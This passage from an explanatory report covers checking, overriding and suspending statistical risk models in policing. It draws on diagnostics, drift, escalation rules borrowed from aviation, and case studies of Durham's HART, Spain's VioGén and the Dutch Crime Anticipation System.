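The team can avoid this with a posterior predictive check, in which it chooses what to compare. The team draws a set of probabilities from the model's current estimates, simulates ten weeks with them, and records a feature such as the number of signals or the longest unbroken run. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the simulated feature is at least as extreme as the real one.

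This check is easier to pass than it looks. In the earlier example of the 20% signal, the experts' estimate might carry as much weight as about ten weeks of evidence, two of them with the signal. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the share of runs simulated before the incident that contain six or more signals from 0.6% to 4%. After the team updates the model with the ten real weeks, the estimate rises to 40%, and 21% of simulated runs contain six or more signals. The result no longer looks surprising, but only because the team used the same ten weeks to adjust the model and to test it.

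The hospital network shows the same effect. The unconditional Z for the babies' diseases was 5.93 when Spiegelhalter and colleagues kept the expert's numbers fixed, and 2.61 when they let the network learn. Learning is useful, and a model that adapts quickly may soon predict well. But an in-house team that keeps adjusting its tables should also save the original predictions, because the adjustments may gradually erase the evidence that the team chose the wrong model.

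### Checking across many cases

When a tool scores thousands of reports, the in-house team can test its calibration more directly by grouping reports with similar scores and comparing the predicted number of bad outcomes in each group with the actual number. In the earlier example about elderly parents, the number of serious violence cases was about nine standard deviations above the prediction, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

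Good calibration overall can hide errors in subgroups. If 100 reports all score 24% and 24 of them end in serious violence, the score matches the overall rate. But if 50 of the couples had recently separated and 18 of their reports ended in violence, the real rates were 36% for them and 12% for everyone else. Police who relied on the score would send protection to the wrong people. They can find such errors by checking each important group separately, as Leonelli and colleagues did with the four groups of women.

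Drift is a change in the cases a model receives, or in how the inputs relate to the outcomes, after the developers build it. A new messaging app might make an old signal disappear, or a new law might bring in kinds of report the force rarely saw before. Wilkerson and Smith recommend processing data in a meaningful order, such as by date, so that the monitors can show when a model stopped fitting.

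A long record of success can hide recent drift. Suppose the 20% signal appears in 20 of the first 100 weeks and then in 6 of the next 10. Z for all 110 weeks is only 0.95, well within the limits, but Z for the last ten weeks is 3.16. The team should therefore check recent results separately, as well as the running total.

All of these checks need outcomes, which may take a year to arrive, but police can check the inputs immediately. If the oldest victim in the training data was 58, the data don't cover a report about a woman of 81. Jensen and colleagues describe a network that monitors pregnancy from blood tests and contains only the diseases that matter for pregnant women. If someone enters a man's results, the network doesn't cover the case, but the ordinary calculation of probabilities won't reveal that. Simple limits on each input would flag the report about the 81-year-old. An unusual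 combination of ordinary values is harder to detect, and the conflict measure may help with that.

### When police action hides the answer

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but police act on their predictions, and this can ruin the data they need for checking them.

In the earlier domestic abuse example, serious violence followed 30 of the 125 reports that mentioned threats to kill, or 24%. Suppose police start protecting everyone in this group and prevent half of the violence. Serious violence then follows only 15 reports, or 12%. By the usual calculation, this is about three standard deviations below the prediction, so an analyst might well conclude that the model exaggerates the risk. If the in-house team re-estimates the tables from these outcomes, next year's reports of threats to kill will score 12%, the force may protect fewer people, and the violence may return.

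The opposite error is harder to see. If the real risk in this group were 48% without protection, and protection halved it, the model's 24% would match the outcomes. If police record what they did in each case, the team can check a prediction such as "12% with protection", but nobody observes what would have happened to the same people without protection.

Investigations have a similar problem. Kent Police use the Evidence-Based Investigation Tool (EBIT) to help decide which minor, non-domestic assaults to keep investigating. It estimates the chance of solving a case from eight facts, such as whether there is a named suspect or CCTV footage. If police close a case because EBIT gives it a low chance of being solved, it will almost certainly stay unsolved, so the prediction tends to be self-fulfilling.

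Kent Police responded by investigating some of those cases anyway. McFadzien and Sherman (2021), in *Hold them or fold them*, report that the force fully investigated 788 randomly selected cases, including 428 that the tool would have screened out. Police solved 19 of the 360 cases that the tool recommended and 3 of the other 428.

This is good evidence that the tool was screening out the right cases, since police solved only 0.7% of them. Because that rate is based on three solved cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%. Those three were also 14% of all the cases that police solved, and victims may care more about that figure than about the 0.7%. McFadzien and Sherman call the result an improvement on the tool's original tests and propose random selection as a continuous safety check.

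The same figures may be a sign of drift. Police solved about 5% of the cases that the tool recommended, compared with 39% in a test on cases from 2016, before Kent adopted the tool. The tool still ranked cases well, but its recommendation now indicated a much lower chance of solving a case. Police would have missed this if they had checked only for wrongly closed cases.

The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing says on its *Research and Consultancy* page that it has built triage algorithms for Kent and three other forces, using each force's own data. Kent's result doesn't show whether the other forces' algorithms work, so each of those forces would need its own random sample. Sampling takes a lot of work. Kent carried out 428 extra investigations to find three solvable cases.

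Kent could choose cases at random because the check gave some victims more than they would otherwise have received. A similar check on a model of serious violence would mean withholding protection from randomly chosen people at high risk, which no force could defend. Police could still look more closely at a random sample of low-scoring reports. This would show whether the model was missing danger, but not how many of its high scores were false alarms.

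### What the checks can miss

Sparse data are the most obvious difficulty. Past lone attacks are few and varied, as Bunnin and Smith note, and a live plot adds only a few weeks of observations. If the signal that the model expects in 20% of weeks really appears in 40%, ten weeks of data will push Z above 1.96 only 37% of the time, so the check would usually miss the error.

Small samples can also set off an alarm too early. In the hospital study, one parent-child monitor rose from 0.04 after the first baby to 2.25 after the second, only because the second baby had a disease that the expert expected in about 5% of such cases.

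Weekly observations may also depend on one another. Suppose the signal comes from an activity that always lasts a fortnight, so that it appears in both weeks or in neither. Six signals in ten weeks are then three events in five fortnights, and the chance of at least that many rises from 0.6% to 5.8%. The model's assumption that the weeks are independent is still wrong, but its 20% probability may be right. Leonelli and colleagues suggest putting the data in a different order and running the monitors again, which can expose this kind of dependence.

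Hidden variables cause the problem that Drury and Smith warn about, in which rival explanations fit equally well. Suppose a signal appears in 60% of weeks. One explanation is that the suspect works on a task in half of all weeks, and the signal appears in 90% of those weeks and 30% of the others. Another is that the suspect never does the task, and innocent behaviour produces the signal in 60% of weeks. If the weeks are independent, both explanations give exactly the same probability to every possible record of the signal, so police could not use a Bayes factor or Z to distinguish them, however many weeks they observed.

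A second signal of the same task might help, because the two signals would tend to appear together if the task were real. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2000) tests ways of finding wrong nodes, arrows, states and starting probabilities in the hidden part of networks that infer what students know. It describes these methods only as having potential.

A suspect who knows about the surveillance can plant false evidence. Laskey gives the example of electronic interference that puts "ghost targets" on a radar screen, which misleads any system whose model doesn't include the interference. Clumsy false evidence may show up as a conflict, but consistent false evidence will pass every check in this section, because the checks test only whether the observations match the model, not whether they are true.

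A suspect can fake silence even more easily. If the suspect changes phones and the 20% signal stops completely, Z is only −1.58 after ten weeks and doesn't fall below −1.96 until week 16. Until then, the model will count the silence as evidence that the suspect has stopped the task, and the diagnostics won't flag a problem.

### False alarms

The usual limit of 1.96 gives a false alarm in about 5% of checks on a model that fits. A team that runs 20 independent checks on such a model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeatedly checking the same record as it grows also raises the chance, to about 19% for ten evenly spaced checks.

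Alarms are harder to interpret when faults are rare. Suppose a force runs the ten-week check on 1,000 signals, and 20 of them appear twice as often as the model assumes. The check will flag about 7 of those 20, but it will also flag about 32 of the 980 signals that are fine, so fewer than one in five alarms will be genuine. The same arithmetic produces false positives when a model scores people.

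A straw model gives the team more control over false alarms. If police fix the straw model in advance and the real model is right, the chance that the straw model will ever assign the data 1,000 times as much probability as the real model does is at most 1 in 1,000, however often they check. (This is Ville's inequality.) A force monitoring 50 suspects with that threshold would have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.

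The drawback of waiting for a factor of 1,000 is delay. In the worked example, the coin-toss model was ahead by a factor of only 37 after ten weeks. If the signal kept appearing at the same rate, the factor would reach 1,000 after about 19 weeks in total, and by then the suspect might have carried out the attack.

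## When should an operator disregard the output, and what should happen next?

An operator who doubts an output has to work out what kind of problem it might have. Someone may have entered the wrong information, or an officer may know a relevant fact that the model has no input for. The model may not fit this particular incident, or it may have a fault that affects many cases. Drury and Smith's rule covers only misfit in a single incident, and the rest of this table is a proposal built around that rule.

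| Problem | Example | Response | Status of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry error | An officer forgets to record threats to kill | Correct the entry and run the model again | Stays in use |
| Relevant fact the model can't see | The man has started asking where his partner sleeps | Override the output and record why | Stays in use |
| Misfit in one incident | A suspect's behaviour matches no plot in the library | Disregard the model for that incident and escalate | Stays in use for other incidents |
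| Fault likely to affect many cases | A model built on couples is scoring reports about elderly parents | Suspend the tool, review past outputs and call in the developers | Out of use until it passes a test |

In the domestic abuse example, forgetting to enter the threats lowers the score from 24% to 2.3%. Rerunning the model with the threats included corrects the score, but a colleague may already have acted on the wrong one, so the operator should also tell whoever received it. *Non-conformance management*, a set of training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency, distinguishes a correction, which fixes an error, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. If the form enters "no threats" whenever an officer skips the question, correcting one answer does not remove the cause, and many other scores may be wrong too.

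Operators can't always tell an override from a misfit at the time, but either way the first step is to stop following the output in that case. An operator who is unsure should then report a possible misfit. An unnecessary report might take up an hour of an analyst's time, but if an officer records a misfit as an override, the next officer may rely on an equally bad score.

Reporting has to be easy, or busy officers won't do it. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe how Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, added a flag for AI involvement to its ordinary patient-safety reports, so staff didn't have to learn a second system. A police force could add a similar tick-box to its override form.

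### Is a flagged model worse than no model?

Whether police should disregard a model after a diagnostic flags it depends on how often the model would be wrong and how often police would be wrong without it. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

Suppose the model doesn't fit 10% of the incidents police use it for. The diagnostic flags 80% of these misfits, but it also flags 10% of the incidents that the model does fit. In 1,000 incidents, it will flag 80 of the 100 misfits and 90 of the other 900. The probability of misfit after a flag is:

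80 / (80 + 90) = 0.47

So the model is still slightly more likely to fit than not. But suppose it gives the wrong answer in 10% of incidents when it fits and 45% when it doesn't, while officers without the model are wrong 20% of the time. The model's expected error after a flag is:

0.53 × 0.10 + 0.47 × 0.45 = 0.26

Police should disregard the model when it is flagged, because it would make errors in 26% of flagged incidents, compared with 20% for officers. This will often mean giving up a good model, since 90 of the 170 flags are false alarms. In those 90 incidents, officers will make about 18 errors where the model would have made 9. In the other 80, they will make about 16 errors where the model would have made 36.

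Over all 1,000 incidents, police would make about 135 errors if they always followed the model and 200 if they never used it. They would make 124 if they disregarded it whenever the diagnostic flagged it, and 110 if the diagnostic were perfect.

The break-even point is the probability of misfit at which the model and the fallback do equally well:

(fallback error − error when the model fits) / (error when it doesn't fit − error when it fits)

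= (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.29

On these numbers, a 29% chance that the model is wrong is therefore enough for police to disregard its output. They don't have to prove that it is wrong, or even think that it is more likely wrong than right.

One flag isn't always enough to reach 29%. If only 2% of incidents were misfits, the same flag would raise the probability of a misfit to 14%, and police should keep using the model while they check further. A second flag from an independent check would raise it to 57%. A force with no estimate of how common misfits are can't do this calculation properly, but it can work out how common they would have to be for one flag to justify disregarding the model, which here is about 5%.

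The calculation also assumes that officers do equally well whether or not the model fits. This may overestimate them, since a plot strange enough to mislead the model could easily confuse people too. If officers were wrong in 35% of misfits and 20% of other incidents, they would make 46 errors in the 170 flagged incidents, compared with 45 for the model, so switching to their judgment would no longer reduce errors.

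### When some errors are worse than others

Police would usually consider missing a dangerous person far worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose they decide that one missed danger is as bad as ten false alarms. The next table splits the same error rates into missed dangers and false alarms for 100 cases, half of which involve a dangerous person.

| Who or what decides | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
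|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that fits | 2 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Model that doesn't fit and exaggerates danger | 5 | 40 | 45 | 90 |
| Model that doesn't fit and underestimates danger | 40 | 5 | 45 | 405 |
| Officers without the model | 8 | 12 | 20 | 92 |

After a flag, the probability of misfit is 47%, as before. If misfit would make the model underestimate danger, the model's expected loss is 205, compared with 92 for officers working without it, so police should disregard it. In this case, the break-even probability of misfit falls from 29% to 17%. If misfit would make the model exaggerate danger, its expected loss is only 57, so police should keep using it. They would do slightly better even with a model they knew to be exaggerating than with no model, although 40 false alarms in 100 cases would put many harmless people under suspicion.

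Police can sometimes tell whether the model is likely to overestimate or underestimate the danger, as with the earlier suspect who skipped a task and so looked less dangerous.

The quality of the fallback matters just as much. With all errors equal again, suppose officers have relied on the model for years and are now wrong 30% of the time without it. The break-even probability rises to 57%, so police should keep following a model that has a 47% chance of not fitting. A force in this position also needs to improve its fallback, or it will have to keep using a model it has good reason to doubt.

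### How pilots handle the same problem

Aircraft GPS receivers approved for flying on instruments have a built-in check called RAIM (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring). It tests whether the satellite signals agree, using at least one more satellite than navigation requires, or the aircraft's altimeter in its place. *Air Navigation*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for pilots, lists two kinds of warning. One means that RAIM has found an inconsistency. The other means that there are too few satellites to run the check, so the position may be right but can't be verified.

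A pilot who gets a RAIM warning before the final approach must not start the approach or descend. The pilot flies on to a set point, abandons the landing, and contacts air traffic control as soon as practical. If the warning comes later, the pilot climbs and abandons the landing. In either case the pilot acts before asking anyone, because the ground system can take up to two hours to detect and correct a faulty satellite signal.

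Police could follow the same order of events as pilots, but they probably couldn't be as strict. A plot model has too few observations in its first weeks for a useful check. If police treated that as a warning, they would rule out the model just when they know least. In the invented example, an unchecked model has a 10% chance of misfit and an expected error of 13.5%, which is still lower than the officers' 20%. Pilots can follow a stricter rule because going around again is usually safe and has few downsides. Police may have no equally safe option, because waiting could allow an attack and an arrest could harm someone innocent.

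Aviation also maintains a fallback for when GPS fails. Aircraft that use basic GPS to fly on instruments must carry another means of navigation. The FAA is removing some of its older radio beacons but keeping enough that an aircraft over the 48 contiguous states is always within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS. It also advises pilots to keep practising with the beacons. Police who want a usable fallback will also have to practise it while the model is working.

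The aviation rule for out-of-service radio beacons suits a disregarded model better than the rule for RAIM warnings. Once the FAA has announced that a beacon is out of service, pilots should disregard its signal "regardless of its apparent validity". After a RAIM warning, the receiver may keep showing a position, which the pilot should treat as "advisory only". A decision-support model's output is already advisory, so that instruction would change nothing for police. If officers can still see the score, they may start trusting it again as soon as it agrees with them, so the in-house team should hide it from the people making the decision and keep a copy for the investigation.

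### What an escalation rule has to settle

The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* tells forces to set out a command structure for each tool and contingency plans in case it fails, but each force has to fill in the details. The settings in this table are invented examples of how those details might differ between two kinds of model.

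| Element | Plot model for one suspect | Tool that scores 1,000 reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A diagnostic passes a preset limit, or an officer reports behaviour the model can't explain | A calibration check fails, high scores suddenly become more common, or several officers report the same problem |
| Authority to suspend | Officer in charge of the incident | Head of the in-house team, or the duty superintendent at night |
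| Deadline | Fallback starts immediately; developers reply within four hours | Fallback starts the same day; developers reply within five working days |
| Fallback | Two analysts assess the evidence separately, without the model | Trained officers use a written checklist |
| Record | Model version, inputs, output, diagnostic, decision and reasons | The same, plus every case that the fault may affect |
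| What developers may hear | Descriptions that a security officer has already approved | Error rates by group, without names |
| Return to use | The model passes a check on observations that nobody used to repair it | The model passes on new reports, and someone outside the in-house team approves |

The IAEA slides quote the nearest published equivalent, a clause in ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It requires a laboratory to define who manages faulty work, when to halt work or withhold reports, how to assess the effect on earlier results, when to recall those results, and who can authorise a restart. The clause doesn't set a deadline for getting outside help or specify a fallback, and a laboratory can often wait for a repair when police can't.

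Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals using clinical AI set safety thresholds in advance, plan how to pause a tool and what staff will do without it, and name the people responsible. They also say that no organisational procedures for keeping patients safe around these tools are widely used.

An operator doesn't need proof that a model is wrong before disregarding its output. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses reported too many alerts. Its first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even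 though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But even correct alerts can disrupt overstretched staff, and many hospitals' sepsis procedures were designed for bacterial infections. Police could watch the share of high scores in the same way, without waiting a year for outcomes. A sudden rise might also mean people are in more danger, so police should investigate before turning the tool off.

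Suspending a sound tool does less harm than leaving a faulty one running, at least on the earlier numbers. In a force with 1,000 reports a year, or about 19 a week, needlessly suspending a model that fits adds about two errors a week, while failing to suspend one that doesn't fit adds about five. This is a reason to let quite junior staff stop the tool and to require someone more senior to restart it. Since the chief constable is responsible for the force's use of AI, whoever approves the restart should be acting on the chief constable's behalf.

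Once a force suspends a tool, it has to decide how many old cases to reopen. Under the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, part of the US federal regulations, a clinical laboratory whose test fails a quality check must review every patient result since the test last passed. Under the same rule, if the police tool last passed a check three months ago, the force would review about 250 reports. Police should begin with the roughly 220 that scored low, because those people may have gone without protection. If the check often misses faults, the tool may already have been faulty when it last passed, so the review may have to go back further.

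Police also shouldn't wait to understand a fault before reporting it. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025), which covers forensic work in England and Wales, requires forensic units to notify the Regulator as soon as they confirm a quality failure, even if they have only basic information. A later report must include what they did to contain the problem, its root cause, and whether it affected one case or several. The code doesn't cover plot models, but a force could likewise send the developers a short warning first and details later.

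The firewall determines what the warning can include. A statement such as "The second signal of the third task appears far more often than the model allows" could help an academic a great deal, but it might also reveal what police can observe. A security officer could approve a list of such statements before any incident, with code names for the signals. The in-house team could then choose from the list during an incident instead of negotiating every sentence.

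Police should return to the model only after it is tested on new, independent observations, not those the team used to repair it. Passing the earlier diagnostic on this new data would lower the probability of misfit from 47% to 16%, below the break-even point of 29%, even if the repair achieved nothing. If the diagnostic caught only 40% of misfits, a pass would lower the probability only to 37%, and police should keep using the fallback.

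### When nobody can be reached

Suppose a diagnostic flags a plot model at two in the morning, the suspect might attack that day, and neither the in-house team nor the academics are answering. The officer in charge should be able to switch to the fallback without anyone's permission.

The model gives a 5% chance of an attack. Two analysts who have looked at the evidence without using the model say 30%. Police assign a loss of 100 to an attack and a loss of 20 to arresting someone who wasn't going to attack. Guarding the likely target carries a loss of 2 and would prevent half of attacks, while an arrest would prevent all of them.

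| Action | Expected cost if the chance is 5% | Expected cost if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 30 |
| Guard the target | 4.5 | 17 |
| Arrest the suspect | 19 | 14 |

Guarding the target is better than doing nothing whether the model's figure or the analysts' is right, so police can start at once. Whether they should arrest the suspect instead depends on which figure is right. If the analysts' figure is right, guarding leads to a loss 3 higher than an arrest would. If the model's is right, an arrest leads to a loss 14.5 higher than guarding would. Guarding also gives police time to reach someone who understands the model, although a suspect who notices the guards may change the plan.

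Drury and Smith mention that police may choose to arrest a suspect once the probability of an advanced phase is high enough. After a flag, police should stop applying any such threshold automatically. A probability from a doubtful model isn't a good enough reason to arrest someone if it's high, or to call off surveillance if it's low.

The officer should report the flag in the morning even if nothing went wrong overnight, because colleagues may be using the same library entry for another suspect.

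## How do police officers use and override these tools in practice?

Rules about when to disregard a model depend on officers noticing that something is wrong. But some officers accept nearly every output and others ignore the tool altogether, and neither habit helps anyone find a faulty model.

### Durham's blind comparison

Durham Constabulary, a force in north-east England, had its officers make their own predictions before seeing the model's. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was for custody officers, who decide after an arrest whether to charge people, release them on bail or offer them an alternative to prosecution. Criminologists at Cambridge built the tool from 104,000 past custody cases and installed it in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*.

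HART classed people as high risk if it forecast a serious offence within two years, moderate risk if it forecast a lesser offence, and low risk if it forecast no offence. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that a moderate forecast made someone eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that tries to reduce reoffending without prosecution.

The tool is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts people using a series of questions, mostly about criminal history, and ends in a vote for one of the three groups. Durham decided that the worst mistake would be to give a low risk rating to someone who then committed a serious offence, so the designers tuned the forest to avoid that mistake. As a result, it rates too many people high risk.

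In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, Urwin (2016) tested HART on 14,882 custody cases from 2013 that its designers hadn't used to build it. HART put 62.8% of people in the right group, compared with 68.5% in the original data. Among people who went on to commit a serious offence, the share it had rated high risk fell from 73% to 53%. This wasn't an outside evaluation, because Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice and one of HART's designers, Geoffrey Barnes, supervised the thesis.

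Serious offending was more common after the 2013 arrests than in the earlier data, so this looks like drift. A check on outcomes revealed it without input from custody staff, and Urwin suggested that the force consider how often to rebuild the model.

Only 2% of the people HART rated low risk went on to commit a serious offence. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* gave the accuracy of low-risk forecasts as 98%, which is apparently the share who did not commit a serious offence. That share includes people who committed lesser offences, so if someone rated low risk was later caught shoplifting, the forecast was wrong but still counts towards the 98%.

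Between 20 September and 9 November 2016, custody officers recorded their own forecasts for 888 cases, without seeing HART's, so that the two could be compared. This table converts Urwin's percentages into numbers of cases.

| | Officer: high | Officer: moderate | Officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART: high | 14 | 102 | 18 | 134 |
| HART: moderate | 31 | 354 | 118 | 503 |
| HART: low | 12 | 108 | 131 | 251 |
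| Total | 57 | 564 | 267 | 888 |

Officers' ratings matched HART's in 499 cases, or 56%. That is not much higher than the roughly 45% expected if officers had assigned the same number of each rating at random. They agreed with only 14 of HART's 134 high-risk forecasts.

Urwin suspected that officers chose "moderate" because they didn't want to be badly wrong in either direction. But HART was designed to overestimate risk, so the officers may have been right about many of the people it rated high risk. The sample also includes no juveniles, and officers often failed to record a forecast, perhaps more often for some kinds of suspect than for others.

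When an officer and HART disagreed, the officer made the decision. Oswald and colleagues give a good reason for this: HART used only Durham's own records. An officer who knew from a national database that a suspect with a clean record in Durham had a long one elsewhere would have a clear reason to override the model.

### Who predicted better, and why Durham stopped

The outcomes were not known for another two years. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports Barnes's preliminary results for people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART's predictions were correct 53.8% of the time and the officers' 52.2%.

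A random guess among three groups would be right only a third of the time. The campaign group Fair Trials is therefore unfair to describe 53.8% accuracy as no better than flipping a coin, as it does in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*. A better comparison is with rating everybody moderate. In Durham's earlier records, 48.5% of cases led to a lesser offence and no serious one within two years, so that rule would have been nearly as accurate as HART or the officers. However, HART's designers had deliberately given up some overall accuracy to avoid the worst mistakes.

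The 1.6-point gap between HART and the officers may be due to chance. Thompson doesn't give the number of cases, but if the two still disagreed about 44% of the time, it would take roughly 5,000 to be reasonably sure that HART was better.

Another pair of figures in the same article is hard to believe. Of the people who came back into custody for a serious offence, officers had supposedly rated 81.2% high risk, and HART 89.8%. But officers gave that rating to only 6% of people in autumn 2016, and about 11% of cases in the earlier records led to a serious offence. At those rates, even if everyone they rated high risk had committed a serious offence, officers would have identified little more than half of the serious offenders. The two percentages probably measure something else.

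None of these results shows what officers did when they saw a forecast they disagreed with, because officers still couldn't see the forecasts when Urwin finished the thesis in December 2016. In it, Urwin warned that officers might use the forecast when it confirmed what they already thought and ignore it otherwise, a pattern called selective adherence.

Thompson reports that Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 (Fair Trials says 2021) because refreshing the model and meeting ethical and legal requirements would have taken too many resources. The force didn't mention a failed diagnostic or opposition from custody officers. By the time Durham stopped using it, HART had produced over 22,000 assessments of 12,200 people, about 15% of them high risk.

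### VioGén: officers who could only raise the score

Spain's VioGén, a much bigger system, estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. Police answer a fixed set of questions, the software calculates a risk level, and the level determines which protective measures police take. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministry of the Interior, 2025) reports more than 7.1 million assessments of 831,500 women since July 2007, and 31,352 police users.

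Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain that until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. This rule is sensible if police consider missing a dangerous man far worse than protecting a woman who turns out to be safe, but it makes the override statistics hard to interpret.

The best-known statistic is that officers keep VioGén's rating in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces it to a 2014 study, so it is old. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, repeats the figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

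An officer who thought a woman was in less danger than the rating implied could not lower it, so was counted as accepting it. Officers also couldn't raise a case that was already at the top level. The 95% acceptance figure therefore does not distinguish officers who agreed with the rating from those who didn't think about it and those who disagreed but were not allowed to change it.

Officers raised the level in the other 5% of cases. If that rate held for all 7.1 million assessments, which nobody has shown, they raised it about 350,000 times.

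Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early days, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to accept its result. He thinks it greatly reduces the bias in professionals' subjective judgement, and he wants police to use both the tool and professional judgement. His defence is reasonable if the tool is accurate, but officers' trust in it isn't evidence of its accuracy.

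### Audits and killings

Outsiders have struggled to check VioGén's accuracy. From 2018 onwards, Eticas offered the government a free, confidential audit, without success. In 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, trying to work out how the system behaves without seeing inside it (reverse engineering). Of the women it interviewed whom police had assessed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk score.

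elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022) lists some of the audit's other criticisms. VioGén underestimated psychological violence, for example, and its rigid questions left no room for explanation. If the audit is right about this, an officer might hear something important and have nowhere to put it. Raising the level would help that woman, but the questionnaire would be just as rigid for the next one.

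Interviews can reveal a problem like this without showing how common it is. The women who agreed to talk may have had worse experiences than most. A University of Valencia team also had limited data, and had to adapt its analysis of each of three Spanish tools to the information it could get (Martínez Garay, 2025, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*).

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the kind of case that makes people distrust VioGén. It also reports that the government has refused an outside audit and hasn't published comprehensive data on how well the system works.

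Even a long list of killings after low ratings is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that VioGén rates 80,000 women low risk and 2,000 high risk, and that men kill 1 in 10,000 of the first group and 1 in 500 of the second. Eight women with low ratings and four with high ratings would die. Most of the deaths would follow low ratings, even though women with high ratings were 20 times as likely to be killed. To judge the real tool, an auditor would need to know how many women received each rating, how many of them were killed, and what protection they had.

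One of VioGén's weaknesses looks like model misfit. Its main model estimates the chance of any new violence by the man, however minor, including breaches of court orders. A man may be unlikely to do anything yet very dangerous if he does, so this single estimate can miss the risk that police care about most. In 2019 the developers added a separate scale for very serious or lethal violence, which uses only some of the original risk factors and sends an alert when it detects that risk.

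The current version, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). A new police protocol followed in mid-2025. The trade union CCOO says it abolishes the lowest rating, "not appreciated", which leaves low, medium, high and extreme. Police can no longer tell a woman that they see no appreciable risk. That seems wise, although renaming a category doesn't improve the estimate behind it. The protocol also includes alerts to judges and prosecutors about cases that could turn lethal, and special procedures for men who abuse one woman after another.

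### The people between the model and the patrol

Dutch police officers usually saw predictions from the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) only after a colleague had edited them. CAS divides a city into 125-by-125-metre squares and the day into four-hour blocks, and estimates the chance of crime in each square during each block. A police data scientist built it using about 50 variables. Police introduced it in one district in 2013, and more than 90 stations were using it by the end of 2017.

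Starting in October 2016, an ethnographer spent 410 hours with police in a large Dutch city, sat in on 90 briefings and, with colleagues, did 18 formal interviews. The police had expected that patrol officers wouldn't want to interpret the prediction maps themselves, so the job went to "intelligence officers", who were supposed to add a little context and pass the predictions on.

The maps sometimes covered entire districts with hot spots, and some predicted car break-ins in places where cars weren't allowed. The intelligence officers threw out the predictions that made no sense, chose a few hot spots and put them on a single slide for the briefing.

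Officers didn't always choose hot spots by where crime was most likely. One intelligence officer had four to choose from, two that appeared regularly and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places. If those patrols then found nothing, it would be weak evidence against CAS, because the hot spots had been chosen partly to avoid boredom.

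Intelligence officers also added names of possible suspects from other databases. At a briefing in June 2018, several patrol officers objected that the man on the slide was far too serious a criminal for them to watch as a nuisance suspect. Their commander replied that the intelligence department must have had a reason, and the discussion ended. An intelligence officer had looked up the name and added it by hand rather than getting it from CAS.

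Patrol officers came to trust the predictions more than their own judgement. One was impressed by how many variables CAS used and called it a monster. Another assumed that the people who understood it had already considered the questions that bothered him. The officers were partly accepting a colleague's opinion, but because it came with the predictions, they treated it as the product of an algorithm too clever for them to question.

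The ethnographer studied only one city and didn't measure whether the editing made patrols more or less effective. It may well have helped, since looking for parked cars in a pedestrian zone wastes a patrol's time. But the editing also removed the most visible signs of problems with the model before patrol officers saw them. A prediction of car crime where there are no cars suggests that the model lacks some basic information, and its developer would want to know about that.

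Editing predictions also takes skill. A developer told Veale and colleagues that when a predictive policing project expanded to new precincts, the people who checked the maps before the planner received them were sometimes not qualified enough.

### Officers who would rather not use it

British officers sound much less impressed. Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four large UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019 for *The 'uberization of policing'* (2020). The interviewees included frontline officers, data analysts and people developing the software.

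Many of the officers thought predictive tools gave them information they already had. A detective inspector had tried one that recommended people and places to watch for domestic violence, and they were the ones she would have chosen anyway. Her reaction was "well no shit, we knew that". Such predictions may still be correct and could help a new recruit, but they give an experienced officer no reason to open the app.

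Others distrusted the data. They pointed out that police records show which crimes officers chose to record, and that stop-and-search data would direct police towards young black men because police already stopped them disproportionately. One officer said that patrols generate new records wherever they go, so "hotspots get hotter". These criticisms should reach the developers because they concern the model itself.

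Some of the most sceptical officers said they would switch the tool off, and others said they would turn it on but rarely follow it. A force that counted only how many officers had the app running would record the second group as users. A chief inspector and a software developer had expected some resistance and wanted to award points to officers who visited the recommended places and publish the scores.

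Sandhu and Fussey found their interviewees through senior contacts at headquarters and don't claim that the results apply to police in general. The officers were also describing what they would do, which may differ from what they did on shift. Still, it would be odd for officers to tell a researcher that they planned to ignore their force's new software if they were in fact following it.

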